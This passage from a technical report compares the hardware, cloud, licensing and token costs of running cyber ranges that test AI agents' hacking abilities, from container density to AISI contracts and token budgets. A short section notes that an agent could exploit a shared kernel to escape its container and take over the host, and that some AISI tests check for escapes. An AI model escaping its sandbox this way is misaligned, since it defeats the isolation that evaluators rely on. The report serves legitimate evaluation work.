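| Containers | 0.32 GB | 6.4 GB | 34 | 569 |
| Linux VMs | 1 GB | 20 GB | 11 | 176 |
| Windows VMs | 4 GB | 80 GB | 2 | 29 |

An experiment with 400 trials would take 17 hours with containers, a little over two days with Linux VMs and two weeks with Windows VMs. Containers allow about 20 times as many trials as Windows VMs in the same time, almost entirely because 17 times as many parallel ranges fit on the server. Their faster setup and reset add only another 16 percent. If the evaluator rebuilt the Windows domains from scratch for each trial, which takes about two and a half hours, the server could run only 12 trials a day.

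The container figure is the least certain of the three. Some networks in AgentCyberRange include large business applications such as Confluence, GitLab and Jenkins. If these added 8 gigabytes to a range, only 15 copies would fit. With containers as small as those of Martucci and colleagues, the server's memory could hold 115.

Processor capacity could also limit the number of ranges. In Mills and colleagues' contest, 12 containers kept an average of 1.8 processors busy. At that rate, a range of 20 containers would need three threads, and the server could support only 21 ranges. A trial would probably need less, because it has one agent that spends much of its time waiting for the model's next command, while the contest had up to 12 attackers at a time. On Martucci and colleagues' server, 50 ranges used between 20 and 50 percent of 40 cores, or at most 0.4 cores per range. Password cracking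 is an exception, because a single agent can use every available thread.

Disk space also limits how many Linux VMs fit on a server. Bokri's VMs had about 10 gigabytes of disk each, so a 20-machine range would need 205 gigabytes, and only nine full copies would fit on two terabytes. The evaluator would need copy-on-write clones to run all 11 copies.

Liu and colleagues do not report how many ranges ran at the same time. Their software gives each trial its own copy of its targets, and they criticize earlier tools' weak support for running targets in parallel. Their eight ranges have 156 machines, which would need about 50 gigabytes of memory at 0.32 gigabytes each, so memory probably wouldn't have prevented them from running all eight together. They tested six AI systems three times on each range at each of three hint levels. These 432 trials would have taken about 27 days one after another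 at the average durations they report, so they had a good reason to run at least some in parallel.

### Larger networks, decoys and simulated users

The server can hold a limited number of target machines, so larger networks allow fewer parallel trials. Doubling the container range to 40 machines reduces the number of copies from 34 to 17 and daily trials from 569 to 285. The loss may be greater in practice, since an agent probably needs longer to explore a larger network.

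With Windows VMs, the number of copies falls in large steps as the range grows. The server can run two copies of a range with 20 machines, the original number, or with as many as 27. A 28th machine reduces that to one copy, which halves the number of trials. The same server could run 11 copies of the five-machine GOAD.

Much of a range's memory goes to machines that the agent doesn't need to attack. In AgentCyberRange, 113 of the 156 machines are decoys, and in the student range built by Martucci and colleagues, 15 of the 21 services were decoys. Without them, the ranges in AgentCyberRange would average 5.4 machines and more than three times as many copies would fit, but the ranges would be easier. Liu and colleagues found that agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness, a problem real intruders also face.

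Decoys can use less memory than the machines they surround. Suppose six of the 20 machines in a Windows range are on the intended attack route and the evaluator replaces the other 14 with Linux containers. The range then needs 28.5 gigabytes instead of 80, and seven copies fit on the server instead of two. But a Linux container is a poor imitation of a Windows computer, and an agent that notices the difference can ignore all 14 decoys.

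Simulated users and security monitoring increase processor load. Mills and colleagues ran ten containers in two configurations, both under attack. The first had nine vulnerable services, an attack machine and no logging, and used 11 percent of processor capacity. The second had three vulnerable services, an attack machine, a generator of random web traffic and a full set of logging tools, and used 28 percent. Memory use was nearly the same in both. The logging tools recorded an average of 642 events every ten seconds.

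Simulated users who work at a desktop also need more memory. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI agents operate business software, running each trial in a container with an Ubuntu desktop and a web browser. The paper reports that a typical server with 16 gigabytes of memory supports about 15 of these containers, so each needs roughly a gigabyte. If half the machines in the 20-container range had such a desktop, the range would need about 14 gigabytes, and only 15 copies would fit instead of 34.

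Some ranges in AgentCyberRange also restart machines during the attack to test whether the agent can regain access, and some have an AI defender that reacts to suspicious activity. Evaluators who add features like these should measure density while everything is running, because measuring an idle range overstates how many machines fit on a server.

### Memory sharing and overcommitment

Hypervisors have several ways to fit in more VMs than the simple arithmetic allows. One is to find blocks of memory that are identical across VMs and keep only one copy, with copy-on-write as for disks. This works well for clones, since 20 machines running the same version of Windows Server have many identical blocks. VMs resumed from the same memory snapshot can share most of their memory from the start. The saving shrinks as the machines run and their memory diverges, and searching for duplicates takes processor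 time.

The evaluator can also overcommit memory, which means assigning the VMs more than the server has. A VM assigned 4 gigabytes may be using only 2, and the hypervisor can give the rest to other VMs. In the worked example, four copies of the Windows range would be assigned 320 gigabytes but share only 220. This doubles the number of trials, as long as the machines use less than 69 percent of their assigned memory on average.

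Overcommitment relies on machines being busy at different times. That is a reasonable assumption for an ordinary company's servers, but less so for AI trials, because evaluators often start many trials at once. The machines boot together, and soon every agent scans its network and sends requests to every machine it can reach. If the ranges are restored from the same memory snapshot, their clocks may also show the same time, so virus scans and other scheduled tasks start simultaneously on every copy.

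If the VMs on a server need more memory than it has, the hypervisor moves some of their memory to disk, and the affected VMs may slow down so much that logins time out. An agent that has stolen the right password might conclude that the password is wrong and stop trying it. The evaluator would record this as the model's failure, although the server caused it. More trials wouldn't average this out, because all the ranges on the server slow down together. When comparing two models, evaluators should therefore run the same number of ranges per server for both and discard trials during which the server ran short of memory.

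Containers share memory by default, which creates a similar risk. Nakata and Otsuka exhausted the memory of a VM and then of a container. The VM slowed down when it reached its own limit, but other VMs continued normally. The container kept taking memory until the entire server slowed down. When they exhausted storage, the VM stopped, while the container brought the whole server to a halt. An agent could cause this by accident, for example by saving a huge scan result, and disrupt every other trial on the server. Docker can limit how much memory and storage each container uses, but the evaluator has to set those limits.

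### Containers inside virtual machines

Evaluators often put containers inside VMs because an agent that exploits a flaw in the shared kernel could take control of the server and interfere with every other trial on it. This loses some of the density gained by using containers. AISI offers Docker and Kubernetes, a system for managing large numbers of containers, for its evaluations, and provides VM isolation through the Proxmox platform for high-risk ones. Some of its tests check whether an agent can escape. Gurramkonda and colleagues describe containers inside hardened VMs as a practical compromise for many systems. *A novel autonomous container-based platform for cybersecurity training and research* describes a range that combines the two by running Docker on a cloud platform.

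The loss of density depends on how many containers share a VM. The evaluator could put each 20-container range in one VM with 8 gigabytes of memory, the size Mills and colleagues used. The containers and the VM's operating system need about 6.4 gigabytes, and the rest is a reserve for busy periods. The server in the worked example could then run 27 ranges instead of 34, a loss of about a fifth. In return, each range has its own kernel and can keep its fixed addresses, and a container that uses too much memory disrupts only its own trial.

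Giving every container its own VM would also isolate the target machines from one another. But if each VM needed a gigabyte, the server could run only 11 ranges, the same number as with ordinary Linux VMs.

A rented cloud server is usually a VM, so containers on it already run inside one. That VM protects the cloud provider and its other customers, but it doesn't protect trials that share it from each other. The evaluator still needs a separate VM or rented server for each range.

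## What do cloud machines and software licences cost?

Ten trials of ten hours each on a 20-machine network cost about $16 in cloud rental if the targets are containers. If the targets are Windows VMs, the trials cost about $147 on one large server or $348 with a separate cloud machine for each target. These are small amounts for an AI company or a government. Building the network costs far more. The UK department that runs AISI awarded a contract worth almost £1 million for attack scenarios on company networks.

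### Hourly prices

Cloud providers price a machine mainly by its memory and its number of vCPUs (virtual processors, each usually one processor thread). Google Cloud's *General-purpose machine type family* lists the machine prices below, which applied in Iowa in September 2026 and include no discounts. The Windows fee comes from Google Cloud's *Cost Estimate Summary* (2025), also for Iowa.

| Use | Google's name | vCPUs | Memory | Price per hour |
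|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Linux machine | e2-standard-2 | 2 | 8 GiB | $0.067 |
| The same machine with Windows Server | e2-standard-2 | 2 | 8 GiB | $0.159 |
| Server for many containers | n2-standard-32 | 32 | 128 GiB | $1.55 |
| Larger server for containers | n2-standard-64 | 64 | 256 GiB | $3.11 |
| Server for VMs inside a VM | n2-highmem-16 | 16 | 128 GiB | $1.05 |
| Bare-metal server for many VMs | c4-standard-288-metal | 288 | 1,080 GiB | $14.23 |

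Google charges 4.6 cents per vCPU-hour for Windows Server, so on the small machine the licence costs more than the machine itself. AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing* gives the same rate. AWS customers can switch off vCPUs they don't need and avoid the licence fee for each one, which helps with targets that need a lot of memory but little processing power.

AWS and Google also charge similar prices for machines. Holori's *AWS m7i.8xlarge Price* lists an AWS machine with 32 vCPUs and 128 GiB of memory at $1.61 an hour in Northern Virginia in July 2026, 4 percent more than the Google equivalent.

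A gibibyte of memory costs about the same in the large server for nested VMs (0.82 cents an hour) as in the small Linux machine (0.84 cents), and more in the large bare-metal server (1.32 cents). Packing many targets onto one server therefore saves money only if they need less memory there than they would as separate machines.

Cloud discounts are large but suit long trials badly. Google Cloud's *Virtual machines pricing* lists discounts of up to 91 percent for spot machines, which Google can shut down at any time. The risk of a shutdown is reasonable for a ten-minute capture-the-flag task, but a ten-hour trial that stops in its ninth hour yields no usable result and wastes the tokens it used. The other main discount is for long commitments. A three-year commitment reduces the price of the 64-vCPU server from $3.11 an hour to $1.40, but the evaluator then pays for every hour, including the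 weeks when there is no new model to test.

### Nested virtualization

An evaluator who packs target VMs onto a rented cloud server usually has to run VMs inside a VM, which is called nested virtualization. The provider's hypervisor runs on the physical server and hosts the rented VM. The evaluator's own hypervisor runs inside the rented VM and starts the targets.

A hypervisor needs special processor instructions to run a guest operating system at close to full speed. Providers normally hide these instructions from the VMs they rent out, but nested virtualization makes them available. Without them, a hypervisor inside the VM would have to imitate a processor in software, which is far too slow for a range of Windows machines.

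The alternative is to rent a bare-metal server, which runs without the provider's hypervisor. Google charges the same for one as for a VM of equal size, but its C4 series offers bare metal only in the largest size. An evaluator who needs one 20-machine range would pay $14.23 an hour and leave most of the server unused.

Until recently, AWS customers could run their own virtual machines only on bare metal. Akaike's *I tried nested virtualization* (2026) reports that AWS added nested virtualization to ordinary machines on 12 February 2026, and that even the smallest bare-metal machines had been expensive. InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Nested Virtualization on EC2 Instances* (2026) calls the feature long-awaited. It carries no extra charge, but AWS's *Use nested virtualization to run hypervisors in Amazon EC2 instances* suggests considering bare metal for performance-sensitive work.

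Google Cloud warns that nested VMs may lose 10 percent or more of their speed on processor-heavy work, and possibly more on work that depends on disks or the network. The slowdown probably matters little during most of an intrusion trial, but it matters more when 20 Windows machines boot at the same time.

Google also doesn't allow nesting on some machines, including the cheap E2 series and all those with ARM processors. The only inner hypervisor it supports is KVM, which is part of Linux, while AWS supports both KVM and Microsoft's Hyper-V. Proxmox, the platform AISI uses for high-risk evaluations, is built on KVM.

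Control over the inner hypervisor is a good reason to accept these limits, because it lets the evaluator use memory snapshots, copy-on-write clones and memory sharing. With one cloud machine per target, the provider runs the hypervisor, and the evaluator can use only the features the provider offers.

### Windows licences

The simplest way to pay for Windows Server is by the hour. The fee starts and stops with the machine, so a ten-hour trial costs ten hours of licence fees. But Google's hourly licences don't cover nested VMs. Customers who run a licensed operating system in a nested VM have to bring their own licences, and Microsoft's terms make that difficult.

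Microsoft licenses Windows Server by physical processor core and lets customers move a licence to different hardware only once every 90 days. An ordinary cloud VM may start on a different server each time, so *Best practices for using sole-tenant nodes to run VM workloads* (2021) calls compliance "all but impossible" without dedicated hardware. The customer has to rent a whole physical server and keep the licensed VMs on it.

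Microsoft changed its licensing terms for the large cloud providers in October 2019. According to AWS's *Amazon Web Services and Microsoft FAQs*, customers can bring to AWS only licences bought before 1 October 2019 or added under an agreement already in force by then. The Windows version must also date from before that day, which rules out Windows Server 2022 and 2025. An AI company or institute founded after 2019 is unlikely to own any such licences.

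Smaller providers can charge for licences by the month. Catalyst Cloud's *Bundled OS Licenses for Compute* lists a price of NZ$13 (roughly US$7.50) a month for every two vCPUs, with a minimum of one month. At Google's hourly rate, the same licence would cost that much after about 80 hours. The monthly fee suits an evaluator who runs trials one after another on the same machines, but it would be a poor choice for 200 clones that exist for ten hours.

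Practice networks such as GOAD avoid licence fees by using free 180-day evaluation copies of Windows Server. Users must activate these copies over the internet within ten days, or the machine shuts down. An evaluator who isolates the range from the internet should therefore activate each machine before taking snapshots.

An expired evaluation copy of Windows Server shuts down every hour, according to Petri's *How To Extend Windows Server Evaluation*. But Windows OS Hub describes a command that restarts the evaluation period, by default up to six times, so an evaluator may not have to rebuild the range twice a year. A Microsoft employee told a user that people can reinstall the evaluation version as often as they need, and suggested a pay-as-you-go licence for machines that run only occasionally (Microsoft, 2026).

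It is less clear who may use these copies. Petri warns that Microsoft does not license them for commercial use. A university studying AI agents is probably in a safer position than a company testing a product before selling it. A company should ask Microsoft or a lawyer before building a large testing programme on free copies.

Desktop versions of Windows are harder to rent. Google Cloud sells hourly licences for only two Microsoft products, Windows Server and the database SQL Server. The "Virtual Windows Workstation" in Google's cost estimate runs Windows Server. AWS offers Windows desktops through WorkSpaces, a separate service for remote office work. An evaluator who wants 15 office computers in a cloud range will usually have to run Windows Server on them too. Windows Server looks similar to desktop Windows and can join the same domain, but it has different default settings, and an agent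 can easily find out which version a machine runs.

Commercial security products have their own fees. Licensing School's *Windows Server 2025 Licensing Guide and FAQs* mentions an older announcement that priced Microsoft's Defender for Business servers at $3 per server per month. At that price, a 20-machine range would cost $60 a month. If Microsoft counted every clone as a server, ten copies of the range would cost $600, even for a single day of trials.

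Some of these products also need a connection to the vendor. Palmer and Chen installed Elastic's security software on every machine in their range. The software sends its records to Elastic's cloud service, so they had to open a narrow path through an otherwise sealed network. In AI trials, a record of the attack would also leave the evaluator's control, including any trick the range's designers wanted to keep secret.

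### The bill for ten trials

The following bill uses the Google prices above and these assumptions:

- The ten trials run at the same time, each on its own copy of a 20-machine range, and every attack lasts the full ten hours.
- The evaluator has already prepared the images. Setup and reset together take one minute with containers and 15 minutes with Windows VMs.
- Each copy has one extra machine from which the agent attacks. The model and the evaluation software run elsewhere.
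- A target container uses 0.32 gigabytes of memory and an attack container uses 2. On the shared server, each VM uses 4.
- Disk space costs 10 cents per gibibyte per month, the rate in Google's estimate. The containers use 200 GiB in total and each separate cloud machine has 50 GiB. The VMs on the shared server are copy-on-write clones and use 1,000 GiB in total.
- The separate cloud machines use hourly Windows licences, and the VMs on the shared server use free evaluation copies.
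- No trial fails. The bill leaves out taxes, internet access and staff time.

| | Containers on one server | One cloud machine per target | VMs on one bare-metal server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines rented | 1 × n2-standard-32 | 210 × e2-standard-2 | 1 × c4-standard-288-metal |
| Hours | 10.02 | 10.25 | 10.25 |
| Machine rental | $16 | $144 | $146 |
| Windows licences | none | $189 | none |
| Disks | under $1 | $15 | $1 |
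| Total | $16 | $348 | $147 |
| Per trial | $1.60 | $35 | $15 |

The containers, including the attack containers, need 84 gigabytes of memory, so they fit on a server with 128 GiB. If business applications added 8 gigabytes to each copy, the evaluator would need the 64-vCPU server, and the bill would double to about $31.

Even without Windows licences, separate cloud machines still cost $159, ten times as much as the containers, because each target occupies a machine with 8 GiB of memory even if it needs less. Google also sells custom sizes. A machine with two vCPUs and 4 GiB, the size that Palmer and Chen gave each Windows server, would cost 13 percent less.

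The VMs on the bare-metal server need 840 of its 1,080 GiB of memory. With nested virtualization, one n2-highmem-16 server holds a single copy of the range, and ten of these servers with 500 GiB of disk each would cost $114 instead of $147. Each server has only 16 processor threads for 21 VMs, so the VMs would boot more slowly.

The shared server's price depends heavily on the Windows copies being free. If the evaluator had to pay 4.6 cents an hour for each of the server's 288 vCPUs, licences would add $136 and bring the total to $283. This estimate is rough because Google doesn't sell hourly licences for nested VMs, and licences that customers bring themselves follow other rules.

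Running the trials one after another would hardly change the cost of the separate machines, because an evaluator pays the same for 210 machines over ten hours as for 21 machines over a hundred hours. Low density makes an experiment take longer on a server the evaluator owns, but in the cloud the evaluator can rent more machines and finish on the same day. For 400 trials, the bill would come to about $630 with containers, $5,900 with VMs on shared servers and $13,900 with separate machines. Providers limit how many vCPUs an account can use at once, so a new customer may have to request a higher limit before starting 210 machines.

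### Charges that are easy to overlook

The provider keeps charging for a stopped machine's disk. Twenty disks of 50 GiB cost $100 a month. If the evaluator keeps all ten copies between experiments, storage costs $1,000 a month, almost three times the bill for the trials. It is cheaper to keep one set of images and recreate the copies when there is a new model to test.

N2WS's *Google Cloud Backup Pricing* (2026) explains that Google bills archive snapshots, a low-cost type for long-term storage, for at least 90 days. A customer who deletes one after three weeks still pays for the other 69 days. Archive snapshots therefore suit a finished range that the evaluator wants to preserve, but not versions that change every week.

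Idle machines can cost more than the experiment, because Google charges for a machine as long as it is running, whether or not anyone uses it. If the ten trials end at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody shuts down the 210 machines until 9 a.m. on Monday, the extra 63 hours cost about $2,050. Shutting machines down automatically after each trial prevents this, though the evaluator must save any logs first. AWS also charges the full machine price for any unused part of a capacity reservation.

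Network charges are usually small for a sealed range, because its machines exchange data only with one another. They rise when the range needs the internet, for example to activate Windows or send security records to a vendor. Providers charge separately for public addresses and for the gateway that connects private machines to the internet, and AWS bills for reserved addresses even when they are idle. An evaluator who gives each of ten ranges its own gateway pays for ten gateways, so it makes sense to finish activation and updates in one master copy before cloning it.

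Staff time is harder to price. Palmer and Chen describe repeated manual setup as a serious drain on the time of senior security analysts, who are best able to design a realistic attack. Suppose such an analyst costs $100 an hour. An eight-hour day spent finding out why a Windows machine has lost its connection to the domain costs $800, more than twice the bill for all ten trials on separate cloud machines. A day of maintenance each week costs $41,600 a year, enough to rent those machines for about 1,200 trials.

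Containers save some of this time because they have fewer services that can fail and the evaluator can rebuild them in minutes. Automation helps with Windows ranges, but someone still has to fix the scripts when Microsoft changes a download or an update closes one of the planned weaknesses.

### Owned hardware

Owning a server can be cheaper than renting one by the hour if the evaluator uses it often. Google rents a server with 64 vCPUs and 256 GiB of memory, about the size of the one on which Liu and colleagues ran AgentCyberRange. Renting it continuously for three years costs about $81,700 at the normal hourly price and $36,800 with a three-year commitment. If buying, powering and maintaining a similar server costs $40,000 over the same period, owning is cheaper than hourly rental when the evaluator uses the server more than 49 percent of the time, but it still costs more than the three-year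 commitment.

This calculation leaves out Windows licensing, which favours owning the servers. The 2019 restrictions on large cloud providers don't apply to a company's own servers, so the evaluator can buy licences for current versions and run VMs directly on the hardware, without nesting. The 90-day rule causes little trouble when the licences stay on one machine.

Cloud providers may also forbid some experiments. Palmer and Chen's range includes a working version of the backdoor hidden in XZ, a compression tool for Linux. They warn that handling live malware can violate the terms of a cloud or internet provider, and they recommend owning the infrastructure. An AI agent that can write its own malware raises a similar problem, even if the evaluator didn't put any in the range.

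The main disadvantage of owned servers is their fixed capacity. One server with 220 gigabytes available for targets can hold two copies of the 20-machine Windows range, so the ten trials would take just over two days instead of ten hours. An evaluator who gets only a few days with a new model may want owned servers for routine work and rented ones for the busiest days. That requires images that run on both and, for Windows, two sets of licences.

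### Buying a range

One public contract gives some idea of what a purpose-built range costs. Contracts Finder (2025), the UK government's register of public contracts, lists a £999,600 contract for "Cyber Range Scenarios for Enterprise Networks", running from March to April 2025. The buyer was AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The listed supplier is "SpecOpsInc" of Seattle. This is very probably SpecterOps, which designed The Last Ones with AISI, although the notice doesn't mention that range.

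A second contract in Contracts Finder (2025) was for attacks on critical national infrastructure, such as power or water systems. The department paid Hack The Box, a company known for online hacking exercises, £590,500 for work from January to June 2025.

Both contracts cover much more than machines. The supplier had to specify a complex network, compatible with AISI's Inspect software, and the tasks within it. For each task, it also had to provide a solution that proves the task is possible, an automatic grader, and measurements or estimates of the human skill required. The notices do not give the number of ranges or separate prices for these items, so readers cannot use them to calculate the cost of a single range.

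Other contracts contain even less information about the cost of ranges. Contracts Finder (2024) lists a £440,000 contract for Grey Swan Security, but it covered both simulated attacks and tests of whether attackers can bypass a model's safeguards. Find a Tender, another UK government register, lists a £5 million contract for research and evaluation support for AISI that does not price ranges separately.

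Even so, the two range contracts show how large the build cost can be compared with machine rental. If evaluators ran a total of 1,000 trials on everything delivered under the £999,600 contract, design and construction would cost about £1,000 per trial. At 10,000 trials, that would fall to about £100. If machine rental cost $35 per trial and the exchange rate were $1.30 to the pound, evaluators would have to run more than 37,000 trials before they spent as much on rental as on the contract.

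A managed range spreads this cost across several customers. SpecterOps hosts ranges with a guaranteed level of service, so customers don't need their own hypervisor experts. The company also builds custom scenarios, but it publishes no prices. A ready-made scenario should cost much less than a custom one because the company has already designed it.

A rented scenario may also be less secret. AISI's contracts barred suppliers from testing the task details on any model with logging, presumably because the details could end up in a model's training data. Each customer who runs a scenario creates more records of its solution, so an evaluator who rents one should ask who else has used it, and with which models.

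## Does the test network or the AI model dominate the bill?

Tokens cost at least twice as much as the machines for expensive models, but the machines can cost almost 30 times as much as the tokens for the cheapest models. In a trial that uses 100 million tokens, the tokens cost from $1.19 to several hundred dollars, depending on the model, while running a 20-machine network for ten hours costs between $1.60 and $35.

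### The price of the tokens

In July 2026 AISI published prices for full-budget trials on The Last Ones, based on the developers' list prices. They were roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and AISI used other providers for them, so its real costs may have been different. A company that tests its own model pays only for the computing power, which probably costs it less than the list price.

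None of the four models finished the range, so the $1.19 is the price of a failed attempt. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32 and then stalled, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older. Evaluators still have reason to test cheap open-weight models, because criminals can run them privately and remove their safeguards.

The $85 is much lower than the cost at Anthropic's basic prices. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026), a blog post, lists Opus 4.5 and 4.6 at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. At those prices, reading 100 million tokens would alone cost $500. Caching probably explains the difference. An agent rereads nearly the same history before every command, so the provider stores the processed text and charges about a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. If 97 million tokens were cached, 2 million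 were new and the model wrote 1 million, the trial would cost $83.50. AISI has not published the real proportions.

Estimates that leave out caching can be far too high. In April 2026 the writer Drew Breunig multiplied AISI's budget of 100 million tokens by Claude Mythos Preview's output price of $125 per million tokens and got $12,500 per attempt. Crosley repeated this figure and later corrected it. Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token as Opus, so a full trial should cost about $425. A full trial with the newer Mythos 5 or 5.1, which cost twice as much as Opus, should cost about $170.

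Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve of Zero Energy cost $168 and its fastest about $50, compared with a median of $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also faster.

### The crossover

The machines cost more than the model when the hourly price of the range, multiplied by the length of the trial, exceeds the token bill. The two costs are equal at:

H = M ÷ P

- H is the length of the trial in hours.
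- M is the token bill for the trial.
- P is the hourly price of one complete range.

For the 20-machine networks priced earlier, P is about $0.16 with containers, $1.43 with Windows VMs on a shared server and $3.40 with separate Windows machines in the cloud. On a graph of cost against time, each token bill would be a horizontal line, and the cost of each network would be a sloping line that starts at zero. These are the points where they cross:

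| Token bill | Containers | Windows VMs on a shared server | Separate Windows machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | 531 hours | 59 hours | 25 hours |
| $46 (GLM-5.2) | 288 hours | 32 hours | 14 hours |
| $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) | 7.4 hours | 50 minutes | 21 minutes |

AISI does not report how long the priced trials took, so this rough estimate assumes the agent issues about 1,000 commands. With DeepSeek V4-Pro and separate Windows machines, the machines would be cheaper than the tokens only if the agent finished a command every 1.3 seconds, which isn't realistic. With Opus on the same network, commands would have to average more than 90 seconds each before the machines cost more than the tokens.

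If every trial lasts ten hours and uses Opus, the test network accounts for 2 percent of the combined cost when it runs in containers, 15 percent on a shared Windows server and 29 percent on separate machines. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, the corresponding shares are 57, 93 and 97 percent.

Where an evaluator should save money therefore depends on the model. Moving a 400-trial experiment from separate cloud machines to shared servers saves about $8,000. That cuts the combined bill by 17 percent with Opus, whose tokens cost $34,000, and by 56 percent with DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose tokens cost $476.

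OpenAI's recent models all cost about $10 per hour of attack. Dividing the median cost by the median time on Zero Energy gives $10.91 an hour for GPT-6.2 Astra and $10.07 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest solve cost about $9.40 an hour. Crosley puts the cost of GPT-5.5's ten-minute reverse-engineering task at $1.73, which is also about $10 an hour.

A separate Windows machine in the cloud costs about 16 cents an hour with its licence and disk, so about 60 of them cost as much per hour as the model. Matching the model's cost would take almost 150 Windows VMs on shared servers, or about 1,300 containers. A test network the size of a real company's, with hundreds of computers, could therefore cost more than even an expensive model.

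With a cheap model, it takes fewer machines for the test network to cost more than the model. Crosley describes a session in which GLM-5.3-Flash, a small open-weight model, worked for eight hours to turn the public details of a Chrome browser fix into a working attack. The session cost $20.40 at list prices, or $2.55 an hour, about the hourly cost of 16 separate Windows machines. If the model used tokens at the same rate on a 20-machine Windows network, the machines would cost more than the model.

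At the other extreme, tokens account for almost the entire cost of a capture-the-flag suite. McFadyen and colleagues use data from 71 such tasks with five attempts each, or 355 attempts per model. At $10 per attempt, a typical cost for AISI's long attempts, the tokens would cost about $3,550. The containers would cost about $50 even if every attempt lasted five hours, so making them cheaper would save an evaluator little.

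Building a new range can cost more than the tokens and machines combined. The two Astra models' 23 successful trials on Zero Energy used only about $6,700 of tokens, if each cost the median amount.

### Why token budgets grew

Evaluators used to limit an attempt to at most a few million tokens because a larger budget rarely changed the result. Older models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes or repeated the same ideas. In its study with Irregular, AISI found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

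AISI gave each attempt up to 50 million tokens, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of one model response each. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At Irregular, easy challenges cost under $1 on average, most harder ones up to $20, and a few nearly $100. The average is far below the maximum partly because an attempt stops incurring costs once the agent solves the task.

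Each further improvement takes more tokens than the last. AISI found that every doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Its report gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million, a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5 points each. If the pattern continued, the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5 after that another 100 million.

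In a June 2026 study, McFadyen and colleagues tested whether these gains had stopped at the largest budgets. In capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. Of the other two, Sonnet 4.5 had got stuck early, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. A model counted as improving if it gained at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens, so some of the remaining gains could be small.

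Harder tasks also need more tokens. AISI compared agents' token use with human completion times and found that agents use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. At the Opus rate of 85 cents per million tokens, a billion-token trial would cost $850. If the agent used 10 million tokens an hour, the trial would also occupy the range for 100 hours, adding $340 for separate Windows machines.

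A small token budget lets AISI compare old and new models. AISI tracks each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete with a given success rate. Without a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the latest models solve so many of the narrow tasks that AISI can't calculate their time horizons. But AISI estimated that raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

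### Longer attacks and the number of ranges

A larger token budget also keeps the range busy for longer. At 10 million tokens an hour, an attack with a budget of 10 million tokens lasts up to an hour, and one with 100 million lasts up to ten. If setup and reset together take 15 minutes, a range can complete 19 of the short trials a day but only 2.3 of the long ones. Raising the budget tenfold therefore cuts daily trials by almost nine-tenths unless the evaluator adds ranges.

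Machine and model costs rise together, so their ratio changes little. If Zero Energy cost $3.40 an hour, the same as the 20 separate Windows machines, the median solve would cost $52 in machine time with GPT-6.2 Astra and $145 with GPT-6 Astra. Machine time would be about a quarter of the combined cost in both cases, even though GPT-6 Astra took almost three times as long.

Failed trials can occupy a range the longest because they often continue until the budget runs out. An agent that stalls, as GLM-5.2 did after step 11, can still use tokens and machine time for many hours. Stopping such trials early saves both but risks missing late successes like those AISI found between 10 million and 50 million tokens.

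To help with this choice, Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high with a very small budget because almost no attempts succeed. It falls to a minimum as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have little chance of succeeding.

The more each fresh range costs to prepare, the more sense it makes to let the agent continue an attempt. Suppose every attempt uses its whole token budget, with a success rate of 20 percent at 10 million tokens and 40 percent at 50 million. Opus tokens plus time on a shared Windows server cost about $1 per million tokens, so a success costs $50 with the small budget and $125 with the large one. If each attempt also carries $100 of the cost of building the range, a success costs $550 with the small budget and $375 with the large one.

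An evaluator can also divide a fixed number of tokens among several shorter attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, counting the ten as a success if any one of them worked. The success rate rose from 50 to 78 percent on a set of difficult medical questions, but only from 66 to 72 percent on TerminalBench, where an agent works at a command line much as it does in an intrusion. They didn't run this comparison on hacking tasks.

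Short attempts would probably be a poor choice for a range. Ten attempts on The Last Ones with 10 million tokens each would use as many tokens as one full trial, but each would fall short of the 30 million that models have needed to finish. They would also require ten fresh copies of the network instead of one.

Long attacks also need reliable machines. AISI expects that test environments will need to support long, stable agent sessions. The infrastructure fault that EconoTimes describes in GPT-6 Astra's twelfth trial could have wasted more than $400 of tokens if it occurred near the end. Using less reliable machines to save 50 cents an hour would save only about $21 over a 42.6-hour attack, and would lose money overall if it caused even one more failure in every 20 trials.

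### Rate limits and slow responses

AI companies limit how many tokens a customer can use per minute. A trial that uses 100 million tokens in ten hours averages 167,000 a minute. If an evaluator's account allowed 2 million a minute, only 12 trials could run at full speed at once. The server from the density example has enough memory for 34 copies of a container range, so 22 would sit idle. Adding servers wouldn't help until the AI company raised the limit.

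The effect of the limit depends on whether the company counts cached text, which some companies leave out. In the earlier example, only 3 million of the 100 million tokens were new or written by the model, or 5,000 a minute. If only those tokens counted, the same allowance would be enough for 400 trials. An evaluator should ask how cached text is counted before renting machines, especially for a model that isn't public yet, because the developer may have set aside little computing power for outside tests.

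When an account reaches its limit, the provider usually rejects the request and the scaffold tries again later. The wait adds nothing to the token bill, but the evaluator still pays for the range. Slow responses have the same effect. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning before each command in their main experiments. Using the full allowance at 80 tokens a second would take 200 seconds, during which the target machines would be almost idle. A thousand such commands would take about 56 hours.

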